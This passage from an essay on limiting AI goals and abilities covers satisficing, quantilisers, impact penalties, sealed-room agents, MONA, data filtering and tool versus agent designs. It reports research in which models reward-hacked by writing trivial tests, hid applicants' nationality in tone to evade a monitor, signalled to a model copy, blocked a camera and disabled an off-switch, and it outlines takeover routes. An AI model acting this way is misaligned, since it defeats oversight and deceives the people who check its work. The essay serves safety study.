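AI could be dangerous without unlimited growth or unlimited resources. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs need enough computers, safe from shutdown, to keep working while they gain power. Epoch AI's estimate implies about 15 digital workers per advanced chip, so 10,000 chips would support roughly 150,000 workers, with a wide interval of about 8,000 to 6 million. A workforce of 150,000 would be far smaller than humanity, but it might be large enough to run a profitable business and pay for more chips.

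An AI program could start with even less computing power if it used each computer it infected to attack the next. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' graphics chips to work out how to infect others. It was a research prototype, though, and on the real internet the owners of infected machines could disconnect them.

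A single highly capable system might need almost nothing beyond what its developers gave it to cause a catastrophe. If a company let an AI manage its servers and write its security software, the AI would already have access that an outside attacker would spend months trying to get. It would probably need more to overpower a country, but it could do serious harm well before that point.

In gradual disempowerment, people themselves hand resources over to AI systems, so a rule against unauthorised acquisition would not apply. Christiano's influence-seeking systems do acquire resources, but mostly by doing useful work and being given more responsibility in return. In cases of misuse, the person responsible can provide whatever the attack requires, such as a laboratory or a laptop.

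The table compares these routes with the classic argument.

| Route to catastrophe | Needs self-improvement? | Needs resource acquisition by AI? | Needs misaligned goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway growth (the classic argument) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many human-level copies acting together | No, though it could increase their numbers | Yes, at least computers safe from shutdown | Yes, and the copies must cooperate |
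| A highly capable system built by human-led scaling | No | Probably, but the access it was given may go a long way | Yes |
| Institutions pursuing the wrong measures | No | No | Only in that AI pursues what people measure instead of what they want |
| Sudden failure of influence-seeking systems | No | Yes, but much of it may be legal | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No, people hand the resources over | No |
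| Misuse of a specialised system | No | No, the user can provide them | No, the user has the harmful goal |
| Accident with a specialised system | No | No | No, a fault is enough |

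## Can an AI's goals be limited so that it does not want more?

Some routes to catastrophe depend on an AI wanting more than anyone meant to give it, such as more computers, influence or time before someone switches it off. Scope limits are meant to remove its reason for wanting more.

### Why a finite target is not enough

The simplest way to limit a goal's scope is to set a fixed target, such as Bostrom's example of making 32 paperclips. The AI might still recheck its count for ever, because its camera might be faulty or it might have miscounted. If it maximises its chance of success, it has reason to reduce any remaining doubt.

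Suppose success is worth 1, the chance of an error starts at 10%, and each check cuts that chance tenfold:

| Checks made so far | Chance of error | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.00009 |

If there is no penalty for checking, the AI never stops, because another check is always worth making. With a penalty of 0.005 per check, it stops after two because the third isn't worth making. The penalty doesn't have to be exactly right, since the AI would still stop after four checks if it were a hundred times smaller, at 0.00005.

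However, the penalty has to cover every resource the AI could use. Suppose the designers penalize it only for using the computers they assigned to it. Running a check on somebody else's computer then carries no penalty, so the AI has a reason to do all its checking there and never stop. The penalty has made things worse in one respect, because the AI now prefers other people's computers to its own. Leaving out staff time, electricity or network access could cause the same trouble, and it is hard to be sure that a list of such resources is complete.

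### Accepting any plan that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for choosing an option that meets some standard instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing AI follows a simple rule:

accept any plan whose expected value is at least t

The designers choose the threshold, t. If t is 0.95 in the checking example, one check is enough, because success is 99% likely after it. The AI has no reason to make a second check, even if checks use no resources.

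A rule that lets an AI accept any plan that is good enough doesn't exclude extreme plans. Buying a small machine might give a 96% chance of making 32 good paperclips, and seizing a factory might give a 99.9% chance. If both meet the threshold, the AI's choice depends on the order in which it considers them. An AI that takes the first acceptable plan it finds would probably pick something ordinary, since ordinary plans are easier to think of. But if the designers set the threshold at 99.5%, only seizing the factory qualifies.

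Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out another way satisficing can fail. A satisficing AI could build a second AI that maximises and leave the job to it, since that plan is also likely to meet the threshold.

### Picking from plans that people would make

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a rule that makes extreme plans unlikely. A *quantiliser* starts with a distribution of plans that its designers trust, such as the plans human workers would come up with. It ranks these by expected value, keeps the best fraction, q, and picks one at random, with more common plans more likely to be picked.

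This gives a guarantee about harm:

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining plan 1/q times as likely as before. So as long as harm is never negative, the average harm can rise by at most a factor of 1/q.

With q at 0.01, the AI picks from the best 1% of plans, and no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be from a human worker. If a human worker's plan would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantiliser's would do so at most one time in 10,000. This bound covers even kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, which is the method's great attraction, whereas impact penalties and resource charges depend on measuring the right thing.

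Suppose there are 10,000 equally common plans, and one of them gets the highest score by tampering with whatever measures success. A maximiser always picks that plan, while a quantiliser with q at 0.01 picks at random from the top 100, so it tampers one time in 100.

If the AI has a 1 in 100 chance of tampering on each run, the chance that it tampers at least once in 100 independent runs is about 63%. The bound also gets weaker when the AI chooses each step of a plan separately, because the factors of 100 multiply. A disaster that takes three particular steps could become a million times as likely. And if the trusted distribution is dangerous, say with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, multiplying by 100 gives a bound of 200%, which provides no guarantee.

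The same arithmetic limits the benefits. If human researchers would find a cure for a disease one time in a billion, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 would do so at most one time in ten million. A smaller q would raise the odds and weaken the guarantee by the same factor. Quantilisation therefore suits work that skilled people occasionally do very well, but offers little for problems that people can't solve at all.

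### Penalties for changing too much

Another approach is to let the AI look for the best plan but subtract points for each plan's impact on the world. The hard part is defining impact, because every action changes something and an AI that could change nothing would be useless.

*Attainable utility preservation* is the best-known definition. Alexander Turner, who also led the work on the power-seeking theorems, proposed it with two colleagues in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The designers pick some other goals, besides the real task, and measure how each action affects the AI's ability to achieve them:

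score = reward − λ × average change in ability to achieve the other goals

The change is the difference between how well the AI could pursue a goal after the action and how well it could have pursued it after doing nothing. Gains and losses both count. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a careful plan earns a reward of 8 and changes the AI's ability to achieve other goals by 1 on average. A second plan, taking control of the company's servers, earns a reward of 10 but changes those abilities by 6. With λ at 1, the careful plan scores 7 (8 − 1) and the takeover scores 4 (10 − 6). With λ at 0.1, the takeover scores higher, at 9.4 to 7.9. If λ is too high, almost any action scores worse than doing nothing. The designers have to find a value between these extremes, and they might discover that λ was too low only after the AI had done something drastic.

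The method partly solves the problem of designers forgetting to list a resource. Money, access and computers are useful for many goals, so gaining any of them tends to change the AI's abilities and raise the penalty, even if nobody listed it. The penalty therefore discourages the kind of option-gathering that the power-seeking theorems predict.

Turner and his colleagues tested this penalty in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. An ordinary agent took that route, while the penalised agent took a longer one that kept the box movable. In another, the penalised agent left its off-switch working when an ordinary agent would have disabled it. The other goals in these tests were random, so the designers didn't have to guess which side effects would matter.

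SafeLife was a harder test. Its levels are large, randomly generated grids based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow or die out. The agent has to create or remove certain patterns, and can easily destroy others while doing so. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner and two colleagues report that a penalty based on just one random goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks and avoid many of the side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

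These results are encouraging about preventing accidental damage, which is a large part of what the tests measure. They are weaker evidence about a capable AI that looks for ways around the penalty, because agents in these grids can't plan much and have little power to gain.

Armstrong noticed that an AI might avoid the penalty by building a helper, because the penalty depends only on what the AI itself could do. For example, a robot that picks berries could build a far more powerful robot that also picks berries, uses any means available and ignores all other requests. The first robot is no better at achieving other goals, so it incurs little or no penalty. It might incur one briefly during construction, while it could still program the helper to do something else. Counting the helper's abilities as the AI's own would fix this example, but the penalty would then need a reliable way to recognise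 helpers, which is awkward because AI agents already routinely hand work to other agents.

### Rewards that end with the episode

An agent that cares only about the next hour has no use for money that arrives tomorrow. Designers of reinforcement learning systems can aim for this by dividing the agent's work into episodes and having it maximise the reward for the current episode only. But even within an hour, a capable agent might take control of whatever determines its reward and give itself the maximum reward.

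*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) uses AIXI, an idealised learner that Hutter designed, as its example of such an agent. AIXI would probably work out that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. If it then saw a way to take over the world and control the key, it would do so, because that is the correct way to maximise reward.

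In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), the same three researchers, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, had already designed an agent to avoid this. Its computer is disconnected from the outside world and sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends at once and every remaining step earns 0.

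The agent can influence the outside world only through the operator, after the door opens. By then it has already received all its rewards for that episode, so it would have no reason to seek power outside the room even if it knew exactly how to get it.

#### What the proof needs

The argument assumes that the agent understands its situation, but the agent has to learn how the world works, and it could learn the wrong thing. Its experience might fit equally well with the theory that its reward is the number the operator types and the theory that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. An agent that believed the second theory might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later tampers with the memory.

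Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's starting probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, ten extra units make that starting probability ten billion times smaller. A theory that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. The agent should therefore end up with the second kind of theory, which gives it no reason to interfere outside.

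They prove that as β gets closer to 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless theories approaches 1. Besides a room that really is sealed and a computer that nobody has tampered with, the proof needs two assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the theories the agent considers.
- Any harmful theory that is accurate enough needs more memory than the true one.

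The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world and a great many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues call it "not remotely tractable" and hope that practical designs can borrow its features. They offer some evidence for the second assumption from a public leaderboard of game-playing programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. This evidence fits the assumption but is far from establishing it.

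The agent is also only guaranteed to be harmless eventually, not while it is still learning. A human mentor chooses the agent's actions in some episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from this. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

Even a perfectly unambitious agent of this kind would aim to give convincing answers, which aren't always correct. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again. That seems right for a flawed proof, but less so for a drug or a piece of software that people use before they notice the mistake. Keeping the agent in a sealed room also rules out most of what companies now want from AI agents, which is to act in the world for hours unattended.

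### Training a model to be short-sighted

Developers can make an ordinary model's training short-sighted without locking anyone in a room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested one way to do it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method changes what training rewards:

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps
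- **MONA:** reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's advance estimate of how useful the step will be, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. A model trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps the overseer considers sensible at the time. The model therefore benefits from gathering resources for later use only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

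Farquhar and colleagues were trying to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. They compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same feedback for both.

In the coding setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An AI overseer rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA did worse on its own tests but better on high-quality tests that it hadn't seen.

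In the next setting, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

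The last setting was a gridworld where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one of the boxes and then collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. The cheating became more likely as Farquhar and colleagues increased the number of future steps that training took into account, which is good evidence that long-sighted training caused it.

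#### Where it stops working

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the coding setting, the model could still cheat by writing a program that listed the expected answers. Flattering users is another example, since each flattering reply earns its reward immediately.

The method also fails if the approval depends on outcomes. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the result in place of the overseer's judgement. The model being trained soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned.

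This is a serious restriction, because outcomes are often the most accurate feedback available and the easiest to collect. They are also risky feedback, since OpenAI's agents learned from them that going out of bounds could earn a reward.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat. For example, an overseer would probably not have approved a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the models of early 2025 and didn't recommend using MONA for them. Their tests with language models had only two steps each, so they don't show how the method would work on a project that lasts a month.

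### Do language models keep to a target?

Many people hope that language models are safer than the maximisers in the classic arguments, because language models are first trained to predict text. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would keep to limited goals over many steps.

The idea came from biology. A body needs its temperature to stay within a range, and too much heat is as bad as too little. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the research, describes Pihlakas's view that AI goals should work the same way, because a goal with an upper limit gives an AI less reason for extreme behaviour.

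The tests are simple enough to do with a pencil. At each step, the model reads the current numbers and its latest rewards, then replies with one or two whole numbers. It can also see the full history. There are four tasks, and each model tried each task ten times, for 100 steps a time:

| Task | What the model should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one quantity near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
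| Two targets | Do the same for two independent quantities | Both sometimes drove one quantity far above its target |
| Diminishing returns | Share ten units a step between two goals, keeping them balanced | Both tended to give everything to one goal |
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily and leave enough to regrow | Claude took too much, GPT took too little |

In one especially bad attempt at the two-target task, GPT-4o mini began sensibly but then let one quantity climb. From step 31, it usually increased the amount it added by five units each step. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at once, and the quantity was 10,984 above a target of 100. That step earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting, and the model was shown both numbers.

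Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when returns were diminishing. From step 11 it gave all ten units to the same goal every time. By the end, each step earned it a little under 1 point from that goal and lost it 460 points for imbalance. Switching to the neglected goal would have earned more points and reduced the penalty. Telling the models explicitly to balance the goals helped, but some attempts still failed.

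Pihlakas and Kuriakose published the logs but no overall failure rates, because they wanted to describe the kinds of failure, not rank the models. Some attempts went well from start to finish. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results don't indicate how often a current system would fail.

#### What went wrong?

The behaviour lost the models points, so although it looks like runaway maximisation, an agent that really maximised its reward would have stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes without choosing between them. A model may continue the pattern in its own recent answers. After 15, 20 and 25, for example, 30 is an easy prediction, whatever the instructions were. Training on rewards may also leave models with a habit of treating more as better when they are unsure.

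Results from *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, also fit the first explanation. Agents often became locked into early assumptions and habits, and their output tended to become more predictable (lower in entropy) as a run went on.

Models also seem to be poor judges of when to stop, which was the original problem in the paperclip example. In *SimulCost* (2026), models chose settings for physics simulations, and the computing time counted against them. They often picked far finer settings than the task needed, and wasted the most effort on easy problems. Some made the opposite mistake and stopped too early. The models had not learned how much accuracy justified more computing time, and neither error suggests a drive to acquire resources.

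Long tasks can also make an agent lose track of its limits. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that understood the general task but missed an exception or a "do not" in their instructions, then spread the error through a computer system one command at a time. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), compressing an agent's history to save space can silently erase the constraints it was working under. Agents can also go wrong for reasons other than a lack of space. In Vending-Bench, where models run a simulated vending-machine business, every model failed in some runs, with no clear connection to when its memory filled up.

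In *BioBlue*, both models could hold one quantity steady but were unreliable with two. This is probably the paper's most important result for bounded goals, because a scope limit usually gives an AI at least two things to attend to, the task and the limit. If this weakness persists in stronger models, writing a limit into the instructions won't be enough for long tasks.

A limit in the software worked better. In the diminishing-returns task, the program rejected any answer that used more than ten units a step, and the models rarely if ever tried to exceed that limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku still chose the wrong goal, but it could add only ten units at a time, while nothing stopped GPT-4o mini from reaching 325. This supports backing up limits on goals with limits on ability.

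### Getting the limit into the system

All these methods assume that developers can give a trained system the objective they intend. This is easy in a gridworld, where the designers write the penalty into the program and the program calculates it at every step. But a large language model has no line of code that specifies its goal. Training adjusts its weights until its behaviour scores well, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour in training.

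A model trained with a penalty for impact might learn to leave things as it found them, or it might learn to avoid only the changes the penalty detects. Its score would be the same either way until it met a situation where an undetected change was useful. The key-collecting AI in Salib's example had the same problem.

A quantiliser can start from a model that imitates people, but its safety depends on the imitation being accurate and on the program actually picking at random from the best plans. If developers trained a single network to do the whole job, they would have to check that it hadn't learned to search for the highest score instead.

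MONA is less demanding than the other methods because it changes which behaviour training rewards and doesn't require the model to hold any particular goal. But Farquhar and colleagues claim only that it removes an incentive. A model that picked up long-term aims another way, perhaps from its training text, could still pursue them.

Limited goals may still be useful. "Finish this task and take nothing extra" is much simpler than the whole of human values, so it may be easier to teach, and a model that learns it imperfectly may still do less damage than one that never learned it. OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack offer some support, since new instructions and software could cut break-ins more than a hundredfold. But that drop doesn't show whether the models had acquired a more limited goal or were only responding to the wording. If they were only responding to the wording,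 they might break the rules the first time they couldn't finish a task within them.

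## Can an AI be built with limited abilities and still be useful?

The main attraction of capacity limits is that nobody has to stop a system from misusing an ability it doesn't have. An AI with no network connection and no knowledge of hacking can't easily break into other computers, whatever its goals are, whereas an AI that only has a rule against breaking in might ignore the rule when it conflicts with its goals.

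Such limits also seem to leave an AI useful, because most jobs need only a few abilities. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a wide range of intellectual work, that only carries out human orders. Each order is limited in scope, so the AI can complete it with bounded effort and resources. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Limited AGI* that such an AI may need only limited material and cognitive powers. For example, an AI that draws up hospital rotas needs to know who is available and how long they may work, but not how to persuade people or make a virus.

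Yudkowsky sums up the approach as "don't run the search". If an AI considers every possible way to fill a rota, including blackmailing nurses, its developers have to trust it to reject the bad ones. It is safer if the AI never looks for such plans. But he warns that an AI could have instrumental reasons to regain the abilities its developers left out, and that they would have to block this in many places.

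### How weak is weak enough?

Bostrom used the word *stunting* for limiting an AI's intellectual abilities or its access to information. Developers could run it on slow hardware, give it little memory or restrict what it learns. John Danaher summarises Bostrom's dilemma in IEET, the online publication of a technology think tank. Stunting the AI too much makes it just another piece of dumb software, but if developers stunt it too little, it may be clever enough to overcome its limits.

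An AI with limited abilities can be both safe and useful only if its job takes less ability than escaping or doing serious harm. This is probably true of planning hospital rotas, but it may not be true of finding flaws in a bank's software, since the AI could use the same skill to break into the bank's systems. Developers can find out how much ability a job takes by making the AI stronger until it can do the job, but it would be reckless to find the dangerous level in the same way.

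A limit on how fast each copy of an AI runs is easy to set, but a company can get around it by running more copies. Suppose an AI is slowed to a tenth of human speed, so that one copy takes ten years to do a job that takes a person a year. If the job divides neatly, a hundred copies can finish it in about five weeks. To slow the whole job, the limit has to cover all the copies together. A limit on each copy is more effective for work that has to happen in order, and it gives people more time to notice what a single copy is doing.

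Memory limits have a similar gap. Developers can restart an AI from the same saved state after every task so that it retains nothing, but this doesn't help if the AI can leave notes for itself in a file or pass them to another agent, as one did in the Hugging Face incident.

Restricting information may also fail because a very capable AI could infer much of what was withheld. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence that knew only facts about peptide chemistry might still work out a lot about the people who collected them, because the data would reflect their instruments, their methods and what they thought worth recording. He also thought any fact could be relevant to any subject for a reasoner with the right background knowledge. This is plausible for a superintelligence, but we can't conclude from this how much a weaker system could infer.

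Bostrom saw stunting as an extra precaution during development. It could slow an AI's improvement and let people test the system at several levels of ability before running it at full strength. Danaher describes a related safeguard, the ability tripwire, which shuts a system down if regular tests show that it is improving too fast or getting close to a dangerous level. Neither safeguard helps much if impatient developers switch the system back on.

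#### Human limits

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed a more specific target in *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity*. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to match a person's ability at that task. They surveyed the limits of human thinking to decide which ones to copy, and also recommended restricting computing power and memory. For instance, an AI might hold only a few items in working memory at once, or take as long as a person to multiply two large numbers.

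People have long experience of what other people can do, so an AI with human limits should be easier to predict and supervise than one that is brilliant in unfamiliar ways. It could still do a great deal of useful work, since people do so within the same limits.

Limiting an AI to human-like abilities would not constrain it very tightly. The people who built the first nuclear weapons had ordinary human memories, and they worked around them with paper, calculating machines and a large organisation. An AI with the same tools could do the same. Karnofsky also argued that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers even if each one were no more intelligent than a person. Human-like limits would mainly reduce the danger from a single exceptionally clever system, and only while its owner kept them in place.

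### Can developers leave out one dangerous ability?

Leaving out one dangerous ability would be better than weakening an AI at everything, but Yudkowsky doubts that this is easy. A general AI doesn't have one handmade part for thinking about cars and another for thinking about planes. Both abilities come from the same general machinery, so its designers can't simply weaken one of them. He raises the same objection to proposals to remove an AI's "drive" or "emotion", which assume that ambition is a separate part.

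Bostrom gave an example of how a system can have an ability without the part that normally provides it. Researchers used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without a capacitor, a component that seemed indispensable. The program succeeded with a circuit that used the tracks of its board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, which it then amplified.

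Knowledge may be easier to leave out than skill. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after trying to filter out text that could help someone make a biological weapon from the training data. A quick search for suspicious terms flagged documents, and a trained classifier then selected which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

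O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, with no loss in unrelated abilities. This is good evidence against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's objection, since a general model can be ignorant of one subject without becoming worse at everything else.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and existing safeguards added after the main training often fail within a few dozen steps of such training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the other methods could withstand. That is an obstacle for an amateur but a smaller one for a government or a large company, because 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models were first trained on.

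The protection was much weaker when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models had never learned these facts, but they could still read and reason about them, so limiting what a model knows works only if its tools are limited too.

The results also come from small models. A more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, as Bostrom feared, and a test on one kind of knowledge provides little evidence about leaving out a general skill such as planning. The ability to self-improve would be particularly hard to leave out. Developers could remove machine learning papers from the training data, but an AI that is good at mathematics and programming already has much of what it needs to do machine learning research. Removing mathematics and programming too would make it useless for much of the work companies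 want from it.

### An AI that doesn't redesign itself

Developers might instead let the AI keep its skills but prevent it from using them to improve itself. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a powerful AI built from algorithms that people understand, which doesn't modify itself extensively. Its power might come from a very large computing cluster rather than from self-improvement. The article's example is an AI that runs something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computers to solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, while its builders continuously monitor what it is doing and which problems it is trying to solve.

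Builders who prevented an AI from improving itself would give up whatever it could gain that way, but several safety problems would become much simpler. They wouldn't have to prove that the AI's good behaviour would survive a long series of redesigns. They could look for human concepts in the AI's model of the world without the AI rebuilding that model in an unfamiliar form. They could also limit dangerous abilities more easily, because they would know more about where those abilities came from.

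Nobody knows whether an AI that doesn't improve itself could be the first to reach a decisive level of ability. If self-improvement brings small gains, a well-funded project could make up for the lack of them with more chips, but if it brings enormous gains early on, no realistic amount of hardware would be enough.

#### Calculators and other loopholes

A project might end up with an AI that improves itself even if it never intended to build one. Arbital compares this with people, who can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic better but invented calculators. An AI that can't change its own weights could similarly write a program to do some of its thinking in a way it prefers. The bigger the gap between how it thinks and how it would like to think, the more often this might happen. Constant supervision would catch most cases but could miss some.

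In the comments on *Superintelligence 13*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggests preventing self-improvement by never letting the AI see any computer code. Another replies that the AI might still build a stronger intelligence in its memory, without access to the program it runs on.

Banning such workarounds would make coding agents much less useful, because they write small programs to help with their tasks all the time. A rule would have to distinguish a script that sorts a spreadsheet from one that makes the agent a better planner, and some scripts might do both.

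#### Is self-modification different from AI research?

In the comments on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano objects that there is no point at which AI that helps design AI becomes a separate thing called self-modification. Researchers already use powerful software to design AI, and their tools will keep improving, perhaps fairly smoothly, until human help adds nothing. Better tools might leave people with more or less understanding and control of the systems they build, depending on the tools.

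He then looks for a version of the worry that he can accept. AI might become very good at designing more capable AI but not at making it safe. People would then have to find a safety method that kept working as the designs changed, or refuse the AI's help and develop more slowly. This problem would come from the AI's uneven abilities and would arise even if the AI were a perfectly obedient tool.

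Christiano argues that if an AI designs a successor without permission, people have already lost control, so the successor adds little to the problem. The exception is a very fast takeoff, in which an AI project that has held off every outside competitor could accidentally create a competing AI on its own computers, and that AI could grow powerful before anyone reacted.

Yudkowsky replies that this kind of scenario worries him. He thinks control is harder than capability, much as steering a rocket is harder than fuelling it, and he expects that using AI to design other AI will help with control "not at all". His example is Eurisko, an early AI program that improved some of its own rules while its creator, Douglas Lenat, had to handle every problem of control. Similarly, natural selection produced human intelligence without making people pursue the spread of their genes as a goal.

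He also distinguishes acceptable self-improvement from the kind to avoid, a distinction that Christiano's objection had seemed to rule out. A neural network in training could be said to improve itself, but this doesn't change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. The improvements worth giving up are those that would make important parts of the system very hard to understand. This distinction matters most if a large organisation, perhaps with better algorithms than its rivals, could give up those improvements and still stay ahead of a smaller project that didn't.

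Christiano doesn't see why using AI systems in research would make the next year's systems much harder to control, if people can control the current ones. He accepts that safety work may be harder to check than work on capabilities, because a program can measure whether an AI has become more capable but perhaps only a person can judge whether it is doing what people want. Safety might therefore be the work that people should keep for themselves, but AI could still be useful for it. He also grants that a flaw could carry over through many redesigns, so keeping the same design for longer might help somewhat.

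Christiano's argument about definitions is the stronger one. Claude now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, and at no point did this stop being ordinary research assistance. Yudkowsky's stronger point, about how well developers understand an AI, applies even before the AI rewrites anything. Today's developers know the algorithm that trains their models, but nobody can fully interpret the resulting weights. A model built with known algorithms can therefore still lack much of the transparency that was supposed to make this kind of AI safer.

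### Intelligence without an agent

Other designs allow AI to be extremely capable but try to leave out agency, the tendency to choose actions in pursuit of lasting goals.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an approach called comprehensive AI services. Instead of one general AI, many systems each provide a service, such as translating a document, designing a chip or testing a drug. Each delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Together they might do every task better than people can, including developing new services, without any single system having a plan for the world.

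This design still allows recursive self-improvement. Drexler expected services to automate AI R&D, so one service might propose new algorithms while others tested them and trained the next generation of services. No system would rewrite itself, but AI would be making more capable AI, and progress could become very fast. He wanted to show that this process doesn't need an agent. If he is right, people could have rapid improvement without an AI that has self-improvement as a goal, though they would still face the problems that fast progress causes.

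In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) go further in limiting what AI does by proposing *Scientist AI*, a system meant to explain the world rather than act in it. One part generates theories that could account for the evidence. Another uses these theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the answers are. If people often repeat a claim about a medicine, the system should estimate how likely the claim is to be true, whereas a model trained to imitate people might repeat it.

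Scientist AI would only answer questions and would have no goals of its own in the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to speed up research, including research on AI safety, and as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high.

The guardrail would need accurate estimates of very small risks. If it allowed any action with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, an agent that took 10,000 actions at that limit would cause one disaster on average. The guardrail would also have to detect harm that comes from a series of steps that each look harmless.

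Users could reintroduce self-improvement to Scientist AI. A company could ask which change to a training method would most improve its next model, make the change, and ask again. Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that asks which command is most likely to achieve some goal, runs the command, adds the result to the evidence and repeats. The combined system would pursue the goal even if all the answers were honest.

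Both designs offer real protection against an AI that develops its own plans. They offer less protection against people who want to build an agent, because the developers have already done most of the hard work.

### Why tools tend to become agents

A tool AI answers questions, and people review the answers and act on them. For example, a tool might predict which chemicals would make useful drugs, while doctors run the trials. Google Maps can plan a route better than any person, but it doesn't drive the car or control a country's traffic lights. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that people have good reasons to want agents.

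Branwen's economic argument is that a tool is slow because it has to wait for people. If a job takes 1,000 decisions and the AI needs one second for each, an agent finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends two minutes checking each decision, the job takes more than 33 hours. The checking may also add little if the AI is usually right and the person is tired, so a company that drops it could save money and see no harm for a long time.

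He also argues that agents think better, because intelligence involves choosing what to do next. An AI learns faster if it can choose which data to collect, and reasons better if it can decide where to use its computing time. For example, a researcher might be looking for the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses, where every higher dose also works. If she chooses each test after seeing the last result, she can always find it in ten tests by halving the range each time, but if she has to choose all the tests in advance, she may need 999.

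This second argument doesn't show that the AI would have to be a dangerous agent. It could propose each of those ten tests and wait for approval, which would take people very little time. Choosing what to measure or calculate is a form of agency, but it doesn't require lasting goals or control over anything outside the laboratory. Bostrom feared that this limited agency might be hard to separate from the broader kind in a very powerful system. A program that managed its own search for an answer might decide that it would search better if it had more computers and nobody could interrupt it.

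The economic argument has held up well so far. Companies have moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that work for hours unattended, even though the chatbots were already useful. But a tool may be almost as useful as an agent where mistakes are serious and decisions are few, as in approving a medicine, because human review takes up only a small part of the total time.

### What limited systems can do together

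A limit on one system can disappear when people connect it to others, because one component can supply what another lacks. For example, a search tool could supply information that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lack.

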